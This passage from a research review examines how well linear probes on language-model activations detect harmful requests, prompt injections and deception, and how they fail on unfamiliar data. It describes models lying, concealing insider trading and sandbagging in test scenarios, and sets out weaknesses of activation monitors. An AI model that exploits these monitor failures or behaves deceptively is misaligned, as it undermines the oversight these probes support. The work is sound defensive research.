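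The small training sets remain a possible cause, since roughly 800 texts are too few to pin down a probe with thousands of weights.

Accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench is also hard to interpret. Both contain only harmful requests, so accuracy is the share that scores above a fixed threshold. A low share may mean that the probe ranks harmful requests poorly relative to safe ones, or that all scores have shifted down. If a probe flags a share f of safe texts and a share t of harmful ones, its AUROC can lie anywhere from t(1 − f) to 1 − f(1 − t). One of the Llama-3.1-8B probes flagged 14 percent of the safe texts in Dolly and 29 percent of the requests in HarmBench, so its AUROC on this pair could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.90.

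Poor ranking must still be part of the cause. In nine of the fourteen combinations, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless instructions than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A shifted threshold would not normally produce that result if the probe ranked the prompts well.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share the same alarming words, and measured how well they ranked prompts separately from how well their threshold worked. On types of XSTest prompt left out of training, probes on four base models reached AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text-only classifier, so activations contain information beyond vocabulary. Probes trained on all of XSTest reached only 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench, a separate collection that includes harmless prompts written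 to sound harmful, and the text classifier reached 0.64. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the harmless but alarming prompts and at most 3 percent of ordinary instructions.

The threshold failed more badly than the ranking. A threshold that caught 90 percent of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19 to 34 percent of OR-Bench's. Part of that drop probably comes from setting the threshold on the probes' own training prompts, since training pushes those prompts' scores to extremes.

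The probes fail on these datasets even though the language models themselves can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models correctly flagged 96.5 to 99.8 percent of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench and wrongly flagged almost none of those in Alpaca and Dolly.

### A meaningless banner

Changing one thing at a time gives clearer evidence about shortcuts than comparing whole datasets. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) did this in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* with a probe for prompt injection, text planted in a web page or other material to give an agent instructions that its user never gave. The agent was Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads screenshots. The attack appeared as a banner on the page, and the probe learned to distinguish pages with the banner from unaltered ones. The researchers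 then replaced the banner's content, keeping its position, size, colour and font, and tested the same probe again.

| Content of the banner | AUROC against unaltered pages | AUROC of the attack against this banner |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle, no text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe responded as strongly to gibberish as to the attack and couldn't distinguish between them. But it ranked the attack above a harmless instruction on the same page in 18 of 20 cases, so it may also have responded to some of the meaning. The conference version, *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* (2026), therefore includes the caveat that the controls "do not prove content blindness".

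The test set had only 20 browsing sessions, so the 95 percent interval for the comparison with gibberish runs from 0.33 to 0.65. There were only five harmless instructions, and the scrambled banners kept the attack's punctuation and mix of capitals. Li and colleagues added the controls after seeing the high score.

The training data contained no matched harmless banners, so training did not penalize a probe for detecting banners in general. Restricting the probe would not have changed this. Li and colleagues varied the weight penalty over five orders of magnitude, and the AUROC against unaltered pages stayed between 0.994 and 0.998.

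Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, extended the test to six language models acting as agents in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel software. In the usual evaluation, the harmless examples are other moments from the same attacked conversations. A classifier given only seven numbers about the conversation, such as its length and the current step, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without access to the model. Kale and Vishwanath therefore compared each attack with the same moment in a run without the attack (its clean twin) and with a harmless notice formatted like the attack (a look-alike). The table gives medians over the six models for applications included in the probes' training data.

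| Probe | AUROC, attack against clean twin | Clean twins flagged | Look-alikes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 80% | 98% |
| Logistic regression with a weight penalty, same data | 0.92 | 59% | 95% |
| Same regression, with twins and look-alikes added to training | 0.98 | 17% | 11% |

The penalized regression does somewhat better than the standard probe, but the penalty may not be the reason, because the regression also balances the classes and uses a different training procedure. Adding matched examples helps far more. They provide information about which features the probe should ignore that no general penalty can provide.

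The shortcut's effect also depends on the threshold. For applications absent from training, Kale and Vishwanath set each threshold to flag 1 percent of the application's own normal traffic. The standard probe then flagged 87 percent of the attacks that had fooled the agent, and the probe with matched training flagged 74 percent. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so the standard probe's tendency to flag them matters little there.

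### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on two datasets. The largest test of this kind, by Fomin, used 18, which makes it a better guide to what broad training data can achieve. The datasets contain 105,000 prompts, 47 percent of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, attempts to get round a model's safety training, prompt injections, office emails and ordinary instructions. Fomin merged two of the datasets for testing because they share a system prompt and an objective, which left 17.

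Fomin used leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing, which holds out one dataset at a time and trains on the rest, as in DomainBed. Standard cross-validation splits each dataset between training and testing, so a probe always trains on text from every dataset it is tested on. Fomin's probes were logistic regressions on activations from a single layer of each of four language models.

| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO |
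|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

On Llama, the chance that a random malicious prompt scored below a random benign one rose from 0.4 to 8.8 percent. Results varied widely between datasets. At a threshold of 0.5, the Llama probe caught 98.9 percent of InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool results, and 42.8 percent of HarmBench. The probe for the smallest Qwen model caught none of InjecAgent.

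The LODO figure is hard to interpret because each dataset's scores come from a different probe, and the AUROC ranks all of these scores together. If one probe gives generally higher scores than another, the figure can fall even when each ranks its own dataset perfectly. Fomin found that the best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so these shifts are large. Some of the loss still comes from ranking errors within datasets, as AUROC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 in the six datasets that contain both classes.

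*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a follow-up on 13 benchmarks, ranked HarmBench's requests against a fixed pool of benign prompts. A Llama probe trained without HarmBench reached an AUROC of about 0.81, which is mediocre but much better than a catch rate of 43 percent suggests.

A probe's accuracy may drop under leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing because the missing dataset held the only examples of some type of attack, so a drop does not prove that the probe uses shortcuts. Fomin checked this by leaving out whole categories. When both AdvBench and HarmBench were left out of training, accuracy on them fell from 71.1 to 44.6 percent, so having a similar dataset in training helps a great deal.

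Two other results do suggest that the probe relies on shortcuts. When Fomin left the Enron office emails out of training, most of the remaining emails came from collections of attacks, and the probe flagged 17 percent of Enron's harmless emails. When the training data included other Enron emails, it flagged less than 1 percent of the harmless emails in Enron's test set. In the test by category, accuracy on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, rose by 9.9 points when the probe trained without the two other injection datasets. Removing more examples should not have helped if missing examples were the only problem.

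### Seven attempted repairs

Fomin tried seven ways of making the probe less dependent on its particular datasets. The changes in the LODO score appear to be changes in accuracy over all prompts, which was 81.8 percent for the original Llama probe. The paper sets these changes beside the 8.4-point gap in AUROC, but they aren't directly comparable with it.

| Repair | What it does | Change, points |
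|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Learns features from which a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Projection | Deletes 16 directions that identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Weighting by inverse size | Gives each dataset equal total weight | −1.0 |
| Weighting by inverse square root of size | Does the same more mildly | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Gives each type of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
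| Class balancing | Gives both labels equal weight, overall or within datasets | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Zeroing SAE features | Deletes features whose weights depend on particular datasets | +0.7 |

Four of the seven only change how much each example counts. They can't break the link between dataset and label, because a dataset of only attacks still contains only attacks at any weight. Class balancing was already part of the original probe, so its failure was predictable.

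Adversarial training changes the features. It gains 0.4 points on average, but its effects are large and unstable, including a gain of 13 points on one dataset and a loss of 9 on another. Fomin found no settings that both raised the average and gave stable results across random seeds. This is unsurprising given the bound that Zhao and colleagues proved for unequal label shares, since the share of malicious prompts ranges from 0 to 100 percent across these datasets.

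To choose which sparse autoencoder features to zero, Fomin refitted a probe once without each dataset and computed a retention score for every feature j:

r_j = the smallest value of w_j(without dataset i) / w_j(all datasets), over all i

A feature counted as a shortcut if its weight fell by more than half in any refit. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 met this criterion on Llama and 22 on Gemma. Zeroing the 22 on Gemma gave the 0.7-point gain in the table. In a separate test on Llama, zeroing the 14 lowered the average AUROC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin attributes this small change to other features that carry the same information, and does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

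The retention score can also make a useful feature look like a shortcut. If only one training dataset contains a certain type of attack, the weight on a feature that correctly indicates that attack will fall when that dataset is left out. The number of suspected shortcuts also depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it would be 7 of 50 features at a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 of 50 at 0.7.

### Why deleting dataset identity hurt

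Of the seven, the projection is the closest to the basic proposal of feature restriction, which is to find the incidental directions and remove them. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a prompt came from. Using raw activations, it was right 89 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent for random guessing. The classifier's weights form a matrix with one row per dataset. Fomin used singular value decomposition to extract 16 main directions from this matrix, then removed them from every activation before training the safety probe.

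Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent. If the average counts every prompt equally, LLMail alone raised it by 2.0 points, so the fifteen datasets besides these two must have lost almost 4 points on average for the overall change to be −1.75. Ten projections that removed 16 random directions changed the average by only −0.02 points. The harm therefore comes from the particular directions removed rather than from losing 16 of 4,096 dimensions.

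Fomin's explanation is that the directions that identify datasets overlap with those that signal an attack. About 9.2 percent of the safety probe's squared weight lay within the 16 deleted directions (a cosine of 0.3 between the probe and the subspace they span), compared with 0.4 percent for random directions. Deleting them therefore removes both shortcuts and attack signal, in proportions that differ between datasets.

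The overlap may be due more to the benchmark than to language models. Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, and these 11 supply 61 percent of the text. By the paper's counts, a classifier given only the name of each prompt's dataset could label 90 percent of the prompts correctly by always choosing that dataset's more common label. Because labels and datasets are so closely linked, removing dataset identity was bound to remove some of the signal that separates malicious prompts from benign ones.

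Identifying datasets separately among benign prompts and among malicious ones would avoid this, because all the prompts in each group share a label, so the label could not help identify the dataset. That would require many datasets that contain both benign and malicious prompts. Until someone runs such a test, the failed projection is good evidence against deleting dataset identity from a collection like Fomin's, but weak evidence that a model represents harmfulness and style along directions that cannot be separated.

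Fomin argues that single-class datasets don't explain the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing. On five mixed datasets, excluding one that is 95 percent malicious, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower under LODO than in cross-validation. This rules out single-class test sets as the explanation for the gap. But the calculation seems to restrict only the test sets, so the probes could still have learned shortcuts from single-class training datasets, and those shortcuts could fail on mixed ones. The datasets' makers may also have used different definitions of "malicious", and no restriction on a probe's features would let it determine which definition applies to data it hasn't seen.

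### Limits of the study

The list of repairs omits most forms of feature restriction, including reduction to a few principal components, a comparison of penalty strengths and a penalty of the kind used in invariant risk minimization. Two other classifiers in the paper give a little evidence on flexibility. Under LODO, both were less accurate overall than logistic regression, which reached 81.8 percent. The less flexible one compares a prompt's distance from the average malicious activation with its distance from the average benign one, adjusting for how the entries vary together. It reached 76.0 percent, and was 10 points better than logistic regression on Enron but 37 points worse on LLMail. The more flexible one, a two-layer neural network, reached 80.1 percent.

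Fomin calls the tuning of the repairs reasonable but not exhaustive, so better settings might produce gains, particularly for adversarial training. The LODO results may be slightly too favourable. For the Gemma and Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer by its LODO accuracy, which a developer facing unknown data could not do. Some prompts also appear in more than one benign dataset, so a left-out dataset isn't always entirely new.

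The study is a workshop paper by a single author, Fomin, who works at Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents. This commercial interest is more of a concern for the paper's comparisons with other companies' filters, which the probe often outperforms, than for its finding that seven repairs failed. Fomin has released the code, so others can try more repairs.

### Changing what the probe reads

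Choices unrelated to restricting features affected results on some datasets more than most of the repairs did. When Fomin read the activation at the end of the chat template instead of the end of the user's message, the share of prompts the Llama probe caught rose from 43 to 65 percent on HarmBench but fell from 71 to 29 percent on LLMail.

David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the input, and read the activation at the end of that instruction. Under LODO, this raised average AUROC by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but only 0.6 on Qwen, where the probe's AUROC was already near its maximum. On HarmBench, the Llama probe's AUROC rose from about 0.81 to 0.91. Asking the model to sort inputs into meaningless classes called A and B worked nearly as well on Llama and Gemma, while an off-topic sentence had no effect on Llama and added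 1.3 points on Gemma.

Their explanation is that the instruction brings the directions that mark malicious text in different datasets closer together. On Gemma, probes tested on a source of malicious prompts left out of their training reached an AUROC of 0.74 without the instruction and 0.93 with it. The evidence comes from the same company as the original study. The best wording also varied with the model and the type of probe, so a developer would have to choose a wording without knowing what the new data will look like. But the instruction helped the probes rank unfamiliar attacks better even though they kept every entry of the activation.

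## Experiments with small linear subspaces

The most direct form of compression is to fit the probe on a few principal components (PCs). Fomin did not try this, but Yoo and Skapars did for deception, and found that the result depends heavily on which PCs are used.

### Picking principal components for a deception probe

The training set had 231 replies, 59 honest and 172 deceptive, from role-playing scenarios that give a model a chance to lie. The tests used three other situations. In "report", the model acts as a trader and chooses whether to admit that it used inside information. In "confirm", it has already hidden this and is asked about it directly. In "sandbagging", it is told to do badly on some tasks on purpose.

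A logistic regression on the full activation reached an AUROC of 0.874 on the confirm data, which left little room for improvement, but only 0.706 on the report data and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained on labelled examples from the test situations did much better with the top 100 PCs of the role-play activations, so those PCs did contain the signal, but training on role-play had found a direction that didn't transfer.

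The experimenters used a greedy search to look for a better set of PCs. The search started with no PCs. At each step it tried adding each of the 100 PCs to the set, fitted a probe to the role-play data using the resulting set, and kept the addition that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the test situation. It stopped when no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001. The search chose PCs using four fifths of the test situation's data, and the experimenters scored the probe on the remaining fifth, repeating this with each fifth held out in turn. On average, the search chose 15 PCs for the report data, 8 for confirm and 14 for sandbagging.

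| Probe | Use of labels from the test situation | Report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activation | None | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 PCs picked by a language model | None | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| PCs picked by greedy search | To choose PCs | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| All 100 PCs | To train the probe | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The gain depends on which PCs are kept, not just how many. When Yoo and Skapars kept the same number of PCs but chose those with the most variance, the probe did much worse on both hard cases. Keeping the PCs with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than using the full activation. Yoo and Skapars also tried the PCs that best separate honest from deceptive replies in the test situation, again with weights fitted to role-play data, and this probe did worse than chance on sandbagging. A PC that separates the classes well in both settings can still make the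 probe worse if deceptive replies score high on it in one setting and low in the other.

### How much the search proves

The greedy search can discard every PC whose weight has the wrong sign for the test situation, so it could succeed even if the probe learned nothing useful from the role-play data. Suppose 100 independent PCs shared the sandbagging signal equally, and their weights were equal in size but each had the right sign only half the time. A search that kept exactly the PCs with the right sign would still reach an AUROC of about 0.79, compared with 0.87 for a probe trained on sandbagging data. Repeating the search with shuffled role-play labels would test for this, but Yoo and Skapars report no such control.

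The three searches selected 13, 7 and 15 PCs, and five PCs each appear in two of the lists. Random lists of those lengths would share about four. If deception had one transferable subspace, the searches should have selected many of the same PCs. They seem to have found a separate good subspace for each situation, which doesn't help a developer who doesn't know what the next situation will be.

The 19 PCs in the second row of the table are better evidence, because choosing them required no data from the test situations. For each PC, GPT-5-mini read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, described the contrast, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. The prompt specified low ratings for surface cues and task-specific phrasing. The highest rating was 6, and 19 PCs received it in both of two runs. One of these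 19 separates denial and deflection from giving details. A PC that separates talk of medical leave from talk of project status was rated 3, even though the greedy search had picked it for two situations.

The 19 PCs that the judge chose closed 78 percent of the gap between the full activation and the greedy search on the report data, and 25 percent on sandbagging. They beat both the 19 PCs with the most variance and the 81 that the judge did not choose. The judge adds knowledge of what lying tends to look like, which the training data lacks. That may also explain why it helped less on sandbagging, since a trader lies by denying something, whereas a model that sandbags just gives a wrong answer.

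The experiments did not include a comparison with 19 randomly drawn PCs, so it is unclear how unusual 0.881 is. The sandbagging gain of 0.056 is small, since the test sample alone gives each AUROC there a standard error of roughly 0.02. All the results come from one layer of one model, with only 59 honest training examples.

The largest omission is that Yoo and Skapars give no AUROC on held-out role-play examples for any of their probes. The loss on familiar data, L in the break-even formula, is therefore unknown, so nobody can calculate from this experiment how much unfamiliar traffic would justify the restriction.

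### Difference of means as a constraint

Other experiments do measure both sides of the trade-off. They test probes whose weight direction is fixed by the difference between the class means. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proposed this method for true and false statements, called it mass-mean probing, and gave a geometric argument against logistic regression.

Suppose truth lies along the direction (1, 0), and another feature, unrelated to truth in the training data, lies along (0.6, 0.8). The difference-of-means probe points along (1, 0), so its score also moves by 0.6 for every unit of the other feature. Logistic regression reduces this interference by tilting the probe toward (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the other feature and keeps 0.8 of the truth signal. *The Geometry of Truth* treats the tilt as a fault because the probe no longer points along the truth direction.

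The tilt may help a monitor if the other feature varies more in new data, because that variation affects the difference of means but not the tilted probe. But logistic regression has to estimate the tilt from limited data and may get it wrong. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) fitted both kinds of direction to separate halves of a dataset. For one small model on English text, the agreement between halves was 0.86 for differences of means and 0.52 for logistic weights, where 1 would be perfect. On Yoruba text, neither method gave a reproducible direction.

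Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, measured the constraint's benefits and drawbacks. They had language models answer questions from four standard benchmarks, then asked each model whether its own answer was correct. They trained a probe to predict from the activation just before the verdict whether the answer really was correct. The training prompts asked for Yes or No, while the test prompts asked for A if correct and B if not, or the reverse. The table shows AUROC for logistic regression as the weight penalty falls. At the strongest penalty, the probe's direction is almost the difference between the class means.

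| Relative penalty | Yes/No, as in training | A means correct | B means correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Raising the penalty from its weakest setting to 1,000 improves every column, which suggests that weakly penalized probes were fitting noise. Before rounding, AUROC on Yes/No prompts peaks at 1,000, so a developer who tuned the probe on familiar data would choose that penalty. Increasing the penalty to 10,000 lowers AUROC by less than a point on those prompts but adds three and six points on the others. This is the clearest case in this literature of a restriction that helps on new data with almost no loss on familiar data, although the new data differs from the old only in the letters the model has to write.

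The constraint made the monitor less reliable under a larger change. When the question became "Is the proposed answer incorrect?", the difference of means fell to 0.650, while a logistic regression tuned on Yes/No prompts fell only to 0.732. Much of the difference of means lay along directions that the negated question disturbs, and logistic regression relied less on those directions.

Other results are just as mixed. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tested probes on medical questions rewritten in different styles. The two methods performed similarly except on clinical notes, where the difference of means did better on all four models, by 0.07 on average. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on one collection of lies and tested them on four others. The difference of means was the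 weakest of their linear probes, with an average AUROC of 0.41, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression. Both scores are below chance, so this comparison is no reason to use either method.

### Truth directions that transfer and ones that don't

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) also chose logistic regression over the difference of means because it transferred better between datasets. Their experiments are more informative about why a small subspace might or might not exist.

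They built datasets of true and false statements of five types: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. They added two kinds of lie, sycophantic and expectation-inverted. In sycophantic lying, a model abandons its own answer to a science question because a self-described expert prefers another. In the expectation-inverted set, the model is told to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. They also used earlier deception data, including the role-playing, insider-trading and sandbagging sets. The main model was Llama-3.3-70B, whose activations have 8,192 entries.

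Every probe scored above 0.95 on its own type of data. Probes trained on one of the five truth types generally worked on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. The expectation-inverted probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements. A score that far below chance is to be expected, because its training data labelled true statements as lies.

A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each as the best specialized probe. It can't be detecting only literal truth, because the expectation-inverted set reverses the link between truth and honesty. So one linear direction works for all of these cases, but training on a single dataset doesn't find it.

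But such a direction need not represent anything general. Suppose insider-trading lies show up only on one axis of the activation and sycophantic lies only on another. A probe with equal weights on both axes would detect both kinds of lie, although they have nothing in common, and would miss a third kind that shows up only on a third axis. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility and warn that new kinds of deception may evade even a broadly trained probe. The joint probe's success can't rule this out, because it was trained on examples from every dataset it was tested on.

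### Why probes that look different can agree

To explain the pattern of transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the probes' weight vectors. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes predicted AUROC on the other dataset only moderately well, with an R² of 0.56 (an R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction). They then weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / ( √(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B) )

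With this measure, R² rose to 0.98. For example, two probes could have weights w_A = (1, 5) and w_B = (1, −5), where the first entry of the input has a variance of 1, the second has a variance of 0.0001, and their covariance is zero. The ordinary cosine is −0.92, so the probes look nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is 0.995, because the entry on which they disagree hardly varies.

The weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts, which makes the close fit less surprising. If probe B separates the test data almost perfectly and probe A's scores track B's, then A will separate it too. A developer can't use the measure to forecast failure on unlabelled traffic, because probe B has to be trained on labels from that traffic.

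The formula explains why compressing by variance achieves so little. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data has fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. Deleting the thousands of directions with almost no variance leaves a probe's scores nearly unchanged, including its mistakes. The shortcuts that do damage lie among the directions that vary, so deletion doesn't remove them. Deletion can help only if new texts vary along directions that barely varied in the training data.

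### Separating general from specific directions

Ying and colleagues used a two-stage erasure procedure to show that some truth directions are general and others narrow. They first trained a probe on all the datasets, projected its direction out of every activation, and trained a new probe on what was left. Repeating this gave several perpendicular directions that each worked across datasets. The accuracy of the first ranged from 85 percent on logical statements to 100 percent on insider trading. They then also removed directions shared by smaller groups of datasets and trained probes on one dataset at a time. These probes remained accurate on their own dataset but fell to near chance on most others.

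Those leftover directions complicate the case for restricting features. They may carry real information about truth in the dataset where they predict the label, even though their failure elsewhere makes them look like shortcuts. In a steering experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, Ying and colleagues added directions to the model's computation as it answered factual questions. Most of the specific directions made the model favour correct answers slightly more, while the general direction made it favour them less. The specific directions that a restriction would discard may therefore be the ones the model itself uses.

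Many directions also lie between the two extremes. When the experimenters erased everything that linearly predicts one type of truth, probes for the other types still worked perfectly on their own data, but they now transferred well to some datasets and failed on others. In a model fitted to these results, most of the shared information was in subspaces common to three to six datasets. If that is right, deleting a direction will usually help on some new data and hurt on other new data, as Fomin's projection did.

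The best subspace may also change when a developer updates the monitored model. Probes trained on four of the truth types scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the base 70B model and 0.62 after the model was trained as a chat assistant.

### The layer matters as much as the subspace

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." The probes from layer 4 on were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", probes at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked nearly every false statement above every true one. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

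Two directions account for this. Truth, t, is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and polarity, p, is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Activations vary with t along a general truth direction and with the product t·p along a polarity-dependent direction. In affirmative statements t and t·p are equal, so training on them can't determine which direction to use. In negated statements, t·p has the opposite sign to t. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10 percent. At layer 12 each explained about a third, and in deeper layers the general direction explained more.

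Earlier work had proposed restricting truth probes to the plane that these two directions span. Poulis and colleagues conclude that this plane reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. Probes restricted to such a plane have also done poorly outside simple statements. In the experiment by Moustafa and colleagues, one averaged 0.48 across the four sets of lies and two layers, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression on the full activation. New probes averaged 0.93 when trained and tested on separate halves of each set, using activations recorded after a follow-up question about deception.

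*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested a two-dimensional compression that uses the labels, which did no better. It partly separated a model's correct answers from its incorrect ones on familiar data, but the separation weakened when the test dataset was left out of training and mostly disappeared when the training data came from a different kind of task. Linear probes trained separately on each kind of data still performed well, so the activations still contained the information needed to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

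Choosing a layer also means trading performance on familiar data against performance on new data. In the experiment by Jang and colleagues, the difference of means at the last layer scored 0.815 on the ordinary question and 0.650 on the negated one. Halfway through the model, it scored 0.786 and 0.783. Using the earlier layer lowered the first score by 3 points and raised the second by 13, without any restriction on features.

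No choice of layer makes probes generalise to every kind of statement. Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts did much worse on statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on an easier counting task with two cities reached an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version itself. Asking the model to judge whether a statement is correct also changed the probe directions. For simple facts, the directions with and without this instruction were almost perpendicular at many layers.

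### Several narrow probes

If different forms of deception have different directions, a developer could run several specialized probes instead of a general one. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach based on experiments with Gemma 2 9B. The training examples in each pair contain the same factual statement and differ only in whether the instruction is to be honest or deceptive. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the instructions explained 71 percent of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of facts and the choice of layer each explained less than 3 percent.

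One experiment used ten datasets to test probes built from instructions for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. A standard probe with general instructions had an average score of 0.689. The single best probe, chosen with a small validation sample, averaged 0.721. Picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results raised the average to 0.797.

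The last figure is too optimistic, because the best of many probes on a given dataset looks good partly by luck. But luck is not the whole explanation, because when Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent by chance. They also generated a test set for each type of deception, so that they knew the matching probe in advance. The matching probe beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases and ranked among the top three in 8, compared with 3 expected by chance.

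The 16 probes represent fewer than 16 separate mechanisms. They fell into four groups, and six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, gave highly correlated scores. Probes trained directly on the test data scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten test datasets, so even a well-matched specialized probe leaves most of the available signal unused.

Running many probes also raises the total false-alarm rate. If 16 independent probes each flag 1 percent of harmless texts, together they flag about 15 percent. To keep the total at 1 percent, each probe can flag only about 0.06 percent. By Gao's formula, certifying that limit takes about 4,800 harmless examples, 16 times as many as for a single probe at 1 percent. The approach therefore suits a developer who is worried about one or two known kinds of deception better than one who wants to detect every kind.

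### Forty-eight similarities

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) compresses activations the most of these studies, in order to make different models comparable. Activations from two model families have different numbers of dimensions and unrelated axes, so a probe trained on one can't be used on the other. Nyoma ran the same 48 neutral prompts through each model and described every other activation by its cosine similarity to the 48 resulting activations, so that an activation from any model becomes 48 numbers. Nyoma then standardized these numbers within each model and trained a logistic regression on them to tell honest answers from instructed lies about 24 facts.

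Probes trained on one of three small models detected lies in the other two with an average AUROC of 0.933 when all the lies came from the same role-play prompt. The average was 0.821 when the probes were tested on lies that a different model told in a bluffing game.

The lie prompts were longer than the honest ones, so Nyoma repeated the test with filler text that made the lengths equal. Probes still transferred between Qwen2.5-1.5B and SmolLM2-1.7B, scoring 0.87 to 0.90. Transfer involving the third model, Phi-3-mini, failed or reversed. The Qwen-trained probe's score on Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near 0. Nyoma found that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler but did not establish why. In a separate test within Qwen, a probe trained on English lies scored 1.000 in four other languages, even with matched lengths.

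Even with matched lengths, the instructions remain a deeper confound. The lies followed instructions to play a role or win a game, so a probe could separate the two groups by recognizing those instructions. The collapse on Phi-3 is still informative, because meaningless filler was enough to reverse the ranking. A representation of only 48 numbers, built without labels, still had room for an irrelevant feature.

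### Removing eight directions and keeping the rest

Jang and colleagues provide the best test of whether the number of dimensions matters or the choice of them, because they compared different subspaces of the same size. Their method deletes a few directions and keeps several thousand. It needs pairs of prompts that present the same answer for judgment under two different instructions. For input *i* and instructions *a* and *b*, they took the difference h_i^(a) − h_i^(b), subtracted the average difference, and found the directions that recur across inputs. With those directions as the columns of a matrix E, the repaired probe is

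w′ = (I − EEᵀ) w

which removes the part of *w* that lies in the subspace. The subspace typically had eight dimensions, and finding it required no labels about which answers were correct.

About half of the squared length of the difference of means lay in these few directions. Removing them raised AUROC on the negated question from 0.650 to 0.802, close to the 0.805 of a probe trained on that question. AUROC on the original question did not fall (0.815 before, 0.818 after). The method also worked on a safety task, where the probe predicted whether a response was safe. Negating the question had reduced the probe's AUROC from 0.903 to 0.480, and the method raised it back to 0.891.

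Removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Removing the same number of top principal components lowered AUROC on the negated question by a median of 0.087, since almost all of the probe's weight lay in them. Erasing the directions that identify the instruction, as LEACE does, left AUROC unchanged, because it targets a shift shared by all texts under one instruction, and such a shift doesn't affect AUROC. The changes that disrupt the probe differ from text to text, probably because the model is preparing to write "No" where it would otherwise have written "Yes".

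In these comparisons, which dimensions a monitor keeps clearly matters more than how few it keeps. It can keep nearly the whole activation if the harmful directions are removed, while a monitor restricted to a plane or a set of 48 similarities can still fail. But finding the harmful directions required knowledge of the shift. When Jang and colleagues built the subspace only from changes of answer format, AUROC on the negated question was only 0.733. To reach 0.80, they needed pairs of ordinary and negated questions, which they took from other tasks. A simpler method, a difference of means fitted to labelled data in both letter formats, scored 0.794.

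A developer can construct such pairs for variations known to be irrelevant, such as wording, language or answer format, but not for a kind of deception that nobody has anticipated.

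## Experiments with sparse autoencoder features

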